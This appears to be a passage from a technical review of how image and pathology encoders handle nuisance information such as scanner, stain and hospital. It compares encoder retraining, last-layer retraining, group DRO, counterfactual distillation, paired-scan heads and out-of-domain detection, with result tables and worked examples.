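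Filiot and colleagues reached a similar view of pathology encoders. In a two-dimensional plot of H-Optimus-0's vectors, the same tissue from different scanners formed clouds of similar shape in different places, which suggested that subtracting a constant for each scanner might be enough to remove the difference. They then tested how well vectors from each layer could match a patch from one scanner to the same patch from four others. In the original encoder, vectors matched well only in the last few layers. The retrained encoder reached the same match quality about eight layers earlier, and its final score was 0.99, up from 0.91. They infer that editing the finished vector can reduce the scanner's influence but not remove it, though a direct comparison with such edits would be stronger evidence.

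The retraining raised the robustness index of all ten encoders in the study, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. The table compares the index with the accuracy (%) of linear heads, averaged over a set of tissue-patch tasks.

| Encoder | Robustness before | Robustness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 | 0.868 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
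| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 79.3 | 80.7 |

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, which is fair for their overall scores. On whole-slide tasks, the average rose for all ten encoders (from 54.9 to 56.6), and predictions of gene expression improved for nine. But the accuracy of linear heads hardly changed on average and fell by up to 1.1 points for four of the ten, including UNI2-h, the encoder with the best linear heads. Retraining therefore probably makes some encoders slightly less accurate. The study also leaves the main question open, as Filiot and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion, because the robustness index doesn't measure how much accuracy a head loses at a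 new hospital. They work mainly at the company that releases two of the retrained encoders.

Low-rank adapters, which Bøe and colleagues used for pathology encoders in 2026, reduce the computing resources needed for retraining. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. If W has 1,024 rows and columns and the thin matrices share a dimension of 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. In Li and colleagues' comparison on ordinary images, such adapters reached 56.2% on the structured tasks, against 47.6% for retraining all the weights and 26.8% for a linear head alone. An adapter limits how much the encoder can change, but what it removes depends on the loss and the data, and training it only to predict labels from one hospital could strengthen a shortcut as easily as weaken it.

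### Nuisances nobody has named

Suppose again that the stain supplier changed in March and nobody told the laboratory. An eraser fitted to the hospital labels makes the hospitals' mean vectors equal. If both hospitals switched suppliers together, each has slides from before and after March, so the eraser is not fitted to remove the difference between the old and new stains. It would help only if the new stain moved the vectors in the same direction as a change of hospital. The autoencoder for Waterbirds has the same limit, because it separates only the two labelled properties.

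A bottleneck can remove the trace of the new stain without a label, provided that the stain doesn't help to predict tumours in the source. Li and colleagues' tests give some evidence of this, since their method received no information about which parts of an image were background. Compared with ordinary prompts, their prompts raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.6% when only the foreground was visible and lowered it from 67.8% to 63.4% when only the background was. Accuracy under a change of population rose from 69.8% to 73.2%. These are improvements, but a model that still gets 63.4% right from the background alone has kept most of the background's predictive information. And if the laboratory processed most of its tumour slides after March, the stain would help to predict tumours, so the bottleneck could keep its trace.

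Retraining the encoder is the best-supported way to remove unwanted information. Filiot and colleagues grouped Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph nodes, without using labels, before and after retraining. Agreement between the groups and the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while agreement with the presence of cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the retraining, so the encoder had become less sensitive to stains and scanners in general. This improvement probably extends to stains from a new supplier, but it may not extend to other kinds of nuisance, such as the age of a clinic's patients.

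Filiot and colleagues describe their recipe only as lightweight and label-free, without giving the loss or the variations it uses, so it is hard to tell what it doesn't protect against. It also worked better in some cases than in others. On lymph nodes, Phikon's robustness index rose from 0.011 to 0.244, so about three quarters of the neighbours that count towards the index were still patches of the wrong class from the same hospital.

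## Is it better to keep the information and retrain the head?

The main argument for keeping the encoder and retraining the head is that no head can restore information the encoder has removed. For example, in the earlier collection, where hospital and tumour status always coincide, a minimal encoder may keep only the hospital, Z = A, while a wasteful one keeps Z = (C, A). With either encoder, a head trained on that collection could fail on a balanced population. A few slides that break the pattern are enough to correct the head on (C, A), but no head on Z = A can do better than chance on that population.

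### Retraining the last layer

The best-known version of this idea is deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest, which now serves as the encoder.
3. Take a smaller set of held-out examples with known labels and nuisances. Keep all of the smallest group (such as waterbirds on land) and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
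4. Fit a logistic regression to the encoder's vectors for these examples, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random samples and average the weights.

In the balanced sample, the background does not help predict the bird, so using it does not improve a head's accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on two image tasks and two text tasks. Group DRO, which trains the whole network and requires the nuisance label of every training example, was the strongest competing method at the time.

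| Dataset | Nuisance | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The correction lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points on a test mix like the training data, because the nuisance helps prediction on that mix.

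Retraining the head can work when the encoder already has the features the task needs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The encoder had evidently kept the information needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. The network started from ImageNet weights, so its bird features may have come from pretraining.

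A harder test used a network trained from random weights. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the nuisance. The bottom half showed the core feature, an item from one of two classes that were harder to tell apart. When the two halves indicated the same class in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained head could predict the core feature well. When they always did, it still could for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks, which training had not required the network to tell apart.

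In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether training the whole network for robustness gives better features. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and satellite images, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than 1 or 2 points. The benefit of robust training had come mostly from better weights in the last layer. The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered more, and a newer network, ConvNeXt, reached 97% on Waterbirds with ordinary training and a retrained last layer.

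Retraining the head has limits even with plenty of data. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, while people rely on shape. When texture and shape conflicted in an image, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised that rate to 34% by retraining the network's last layer on images with scrambled textures. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

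The method also balances only what somebody has labelled, so an unrecorded change of stain could still predict the label in the balanced set.

### Weighting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

The version that Zhou and colleagues use also limits the weight q(g) of a group to p(g)/α, where p(g) is the group's share of the training data. With α = 0.2, no group can count for more than five times its share. If the groups are the four combinations of tumour status and hospital, a head that relies on the hospital has a high loss on the groups where the usual link between hospital and tumour status fails. Training gives those groups more weight until relying on the hospital no longer lowers the weighted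 loss.

This works because some mixture of the four groups is balanced. If the data are divided differently, there may be no balanced mixture. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. In a hospital version of their example, each hospital supplies half of each group, and the table shows the share of slides with tumours.

| | Hospital 0 | Hospital 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
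| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

If group 1 has weight q and group 2 has weight 1 − q, the weighted share of tumours is 0.5q at hospital 0 and 0.5 + 0.5q at hospital 1. The difference is 50 percentage points for every q, so the hospital predicts the label whatever the group weights. Giving more weight to tumours from hospital 0 and healthy slides from hospital 1 would weaken this pattern. But those tumours are all in group 1 and those healthy slides are all in group 2, and raising either group's weight also raises the weight of slides that fit the pattern.

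Their remedy, group-conditional DRO, also weights individual examples within each group. In each group, the examples with the highest losses get a weight of 1/β, and the others get a lower weight. The share of examples that get the higher weight is smaller in larger groups. With β = 0.2, it is about 18% in a group that makes up a tenth of the data and 2% in one that makes up nine tenths. In the example above, tripling the weight of the exceptions would balance the data exactly.

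Zhou and colleagues tested this on CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of tweets in which dialect correlates with the label for abusive language. They fine-tuned whole pretrained networks, though the same losses can train a head. Each "matching" group is one combination of label and nuisance, while "mismatched" groups mix several. The figures are worst-group accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, matching | Group DRO, mismatched | Group-conditional DRO, mismatched |
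|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With mismatched groups, group DRO did about as well as ordinary training, and the new method recovered much of the difference. On the tweets, the new method helped even when the groups came from clustering the texts automatically (45.1%, against 34.5% for the better version of group DRO), although average accuracy fell by about 9 points.

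The method still needs some information about the nuisance, though less than group DRO does. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data labelled with the correct groups. A high loss is also an imperfect sign of an exception, because mislabelled slides have a high loss too.

### Eight exceptions

Most of these benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of exceptions to learn from. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the methods with far fewer. They made two versions of each of four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the first version, nuisance and label agreed 98% of the time. In the second, the nuisance appeared in half the images of one class and 2% of the other. In both versions, each rare combination had eight training images and two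 validation images. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural correlation and had at least 93 training images in every group.

They first trained the networks from scratch and then corrected them. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over the four groups. Where a dataset has two versions, the table uses the first.

| Task (nuisance) | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
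|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

Retraining the last layer did little except on the follicles and, to a lesser extent, the tissue. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this was not a fair test of the method. To give every method the same data, they reused training images instead of holding some back. The networks had usually memorised those images, so the loss was close to zero and the new last layer had almost nothing to learn from.

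The strongest evidence for keeping the features comes from counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), although Delzer and Bender do not present it that way. CFKD alters each image just enough to change the network's answer and asks an expert whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. In these tests, a second network trained on unbiased data served as the expert. Delzer and Bender suggest that on the squares, adjusting only the last layer may not have been enough to remove the bias. But CFKD also fine-tuned only the last layer, and it reached 94.5% on the same network. So the features were good enough, and the other method lacked suitable data. CFKD got that data from an expert with knowledge that the biased collection did not contain. CFKD also doesn't always help. On the second version of the tissue task it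 brought no improvement, while retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%.

Having few exceptions also makes it hard to choose between models. Suppose the validation set has two images of each of the two rare combinations, and a model only guesses on them. It has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a laboratory compares 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores consistently overestimated test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

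They also had difficulty doing without nuisance labels. They tried to recover the labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions the network used, and got usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. In one of these, only 20% of the images assigned to a rare group belonged there. On the tissue images, the clustering detected a black bar across a few slides but not which hospital the slides came from.

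One solution is to collect more exceptions, but this can require a lot of labelling. If hospital and tumour status agree on 95% of slides, each of the two rare combinations makes up 2.5%, so finding 50 slides of each means labelling about 2,000.

### Two scans of the same slide

A head can be corrected for scanner differences without finding any exceptions. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, scanned the same glass slides on two scanners and trained heads to give both images the same score. They kept eight pathology encoders frozen, including UNI2, Virchow2 and Phikon-v2, and used 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. The two tasks were predicting survival in bowel cancer and predicting whether an early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

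The head turns the vectors of a slide's many patches into one score s. Henriksen and colleagues trained it with the loss

classification loss + λ₁ × patch loss + λ₂ × (s − s′)²,

where s′ is the score for the other scan of the slide. The patch loss is a contrastive one. Inside the head, it pulls together the vectors of the same spot on the two scans and pushes apart those of different patients. A head that gave every slide the same score would make the last term zero, so the weights need care. Small weights improved both consistency and accuracy, and very large ones reduced accuracy. The best values ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and the task, which means that a laboratory needs separate data to set them.

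In the survival test, nearly 2,900 patients had one slide scanned on five scanners in Norway and a second slide from the same tumour prepared and scanned in Britain. Heads trained in the ordinary way put a patient's images in the same risk class 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the encoder. With the extra losses, agreement exceeded 93% for six of the eight encoders. Accuracy at ranking patients by survival improved significantly for every encoder except Virchow2. In the lymph node task, accuracy improved for all eight encoders, and with Virchow2 the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement from 80% to 97%.

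The encoders all retained information about the scanner. For each one, a linear probe trained on one patient group identified the scanner in another with 98.6% to 100% accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that a head can learn to ignore a nuisance that is easy to decode from its input.

Most of the gain in consistency came from the term that compares final scores. The patch loss alone gave modest and uneven benefits. Henriksen and colleagues infer that later layers can amplify small remaining differences between scans if those differences help predict the training labels. This is a reason to judge a correction by the final predictions rather than the vectors. Filiot and colleagues, who retrained the encoders instead, relied mainly on the robustness index, so the two approaches are hard to compare.

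Scanning a slide twice costs money, though only during training, and it varies only the scanner. The test included slides prepared in another country, but these account for just 5 of the 15 possible pairs among a patient's six images, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of stain alone. For one group of patients with a single scan each, the researchers made an artificial second scan by heavily distorting the first. They expect artificial pairs to work in general, though less well than real ones.

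### Features the encoder never learned

A head can reweight only the features the encoder supplies. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) argues that supervised pretraining often leaves out useful features, because a network stops learning new ones once the features it already has explain the labels.

Their example has two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates all four points, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest. If that is (−1, 0), the rule "positive if φ₁ exceeds ½" classifies the other three correctly without using φ₂. A network biased toward using few features will learn only φ₁. In another population, with half of the examples at (0, 1) and a quarter at each of the positive points, a linear head on φ₂ would be perfect,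 but a linear head on φ₁ gets at most 75% right.

The paper describes such losses as permanent, which is too strong for this example. The encoder has lost information that a linear head can use, but φ₁ still determines the label. All the positive points have φ₁ = ±1 and all the negative ones have φ₁ = 0, so a head that squares φ₁ makes no errors.

The experiments are more persuasive. Yang, Zhang and Bottou trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starting points and joined their vectors end to end. They trained each network in a larger set for fewer steps to keep the total training time about the same. The table gives the accuracy (%) of linear heads.

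| Encoder | ImageNet | iNaturalist species | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 450,000 steps | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
| 2 networks, 200,000 steps each | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
| 5 networks, 80,000 steps each | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

The networks were equally accurate on ImageNet, but they had evidently learned different features that were not equally useful for other tasks. Part of the gain may come from the joined vector being longer, which gives the head five times as many weights to fit.

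They also revisit the two-part images of Kirichenko and colleagues. When the halves agreed 99% of the time, the retrained head was less accurate than a network trained directly on the core feature, by 3 points for clothing and 9 points for cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues had described these results as almost matching the best possible accuracy. Their benchmark network was trained and tested on images with the misleading half blacked out, which is an easier task, so the 9-point gap probably overstates what the encoder had lost, though a gap of that size would still matter in a clinic.

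Richer vectors are not necessarily safer, because they also hold more nuisance information, and these tests covered new tasks rather than new populations. Richer vectors make a correction possible, but the head still needs data that show which features to use.

### Noticing a foreign image

Information that is useless for the label may help to recognise an input that the model should not judge at all, such as a chest X-ray sent to a tumour classifier by mistake. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, call the properties that mark an image as belonging to its field x_d, and assume that they are independent of the properties that determine the class. If all the training images come from one field, x_d does not help to predict the label. They prove that a minimal sufficient representation then satisfies

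I(x_d; Z) = 0.

This is close to Achille and Soatto's bound on nuisances, but they saw it as an advantage that a minimal representation drops everything irrelevant to the label. Here, dropping that information leaves the model unable to detect that an X-ray isn't tissue.

The experiments used eleven narrow datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images and playing cards. A detector had to flag either images of a different kind, such as handwritten digits, or images of the same kind from classes left out of training. The table gives the percentage of familiar images that a detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over ten of the datasets. The trained network is a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights.

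| Detector | Foreign images | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the trained network | 38.9 | 61.8 |
| Distance to neighbours, trained network's vectors | 25.8 | 64.4 |
| Distance to neighbours, frozen DINOv2 vectors | 0.9 | 79.7 |
| DINOv2 filter first, then trained network's vectors | 2.5 | 64.3 |

The frozen general encoder was almost perfect at spotting foreign images and worst at spotting new classes. Using it as a first filter for another method combined the strengths of both. It did poorly on photographs of rocks, a dataset excluded from the averages, where a few odd training images (one shows a marble countertop) forced a very loose threshold.

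The theorem explains less of this than the paper suggests, because it applies to minimal representations and ordinary training does not enforce minimality. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d; Z). Their results for colon tissue indicate that the trained network had kept much of the domain information, because false alarms fell from 53% to 13% when the detector used that network's vectors instead of its confidence. The practical advice still holds. A laboratory with a frozen encoder already has the vectors for such a filter, and erasing whatever the tumour label doesn't need could ruin them. The tests did not include a subtler change such as a new scanner.

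### Using a nuisance where it helps

Removing a nuisance can also make ordinary predictions worse. Khani and Liang showed this in 2021 for linear regression with exact labels and fewer examples than features, where many sets of weights fit the data and training picks the smallest. Suppose a severity score is y = c₁ + c₂, a nuisance is s = c₁ + 0.5c₂, and c₂ is 0 on every training slide. Without the nuisance, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on c₁ and 0 on c₂, so a new slide with c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1 gets a score of 0 when the truth is 1. With the nuisance, the weights are ½ on c₁ and ½ on s, and the slide gets a slightly better score of 0.25. If the nuisance were c₁ − 0.5c₂ instead, the score would be −0.25, and removing the nuisance would help. A laboratory rarely knows which case applies, because that depends on how the nuisance relates to features that the training data do not cover.

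A nuisance is most useful when the encoder has lost some of the information about the label. In the earlier example of a blurred tumour component, z₁ = y + noise, the best head for the source used the hospital, which reduced errors there but more than doubled them on a balanced target. For populations between these two, using the hospital reduces errors if hospital and tumour status agree on more than about 77% of slides. Permanently discarding the hospital information would lower accuracy in every population above that threshold.

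Environment-adaptive covariate selection, a method from January 2026, therefore chooses inputs separately for each population and keeps a nuisance where it helps. In the blurred example, a laboratory could pick its head using only unlabelled slides from the target. If y and a are coded as −1 or +1 and the noise is independent of both, the average of z₁ × a over these slides equals the correlation between tumour status and hospital. This correlation is 0.9 in the source, 0 in a balanced target and 0.55 at the break-even point.

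The calculation fails if the shift also changes z₁. Suppose new scanners add 0.6 to z₁ at hospital 1 and subtract 0.6 at hospital 0. In a balanced target the average is then 0.6 instead of 0, so the laboratory would decide to use the hospital. Its error rate would be 43%, compared with 20% using z₁ alone. The laboratory could detect the mistake only with labelled slides from the target.
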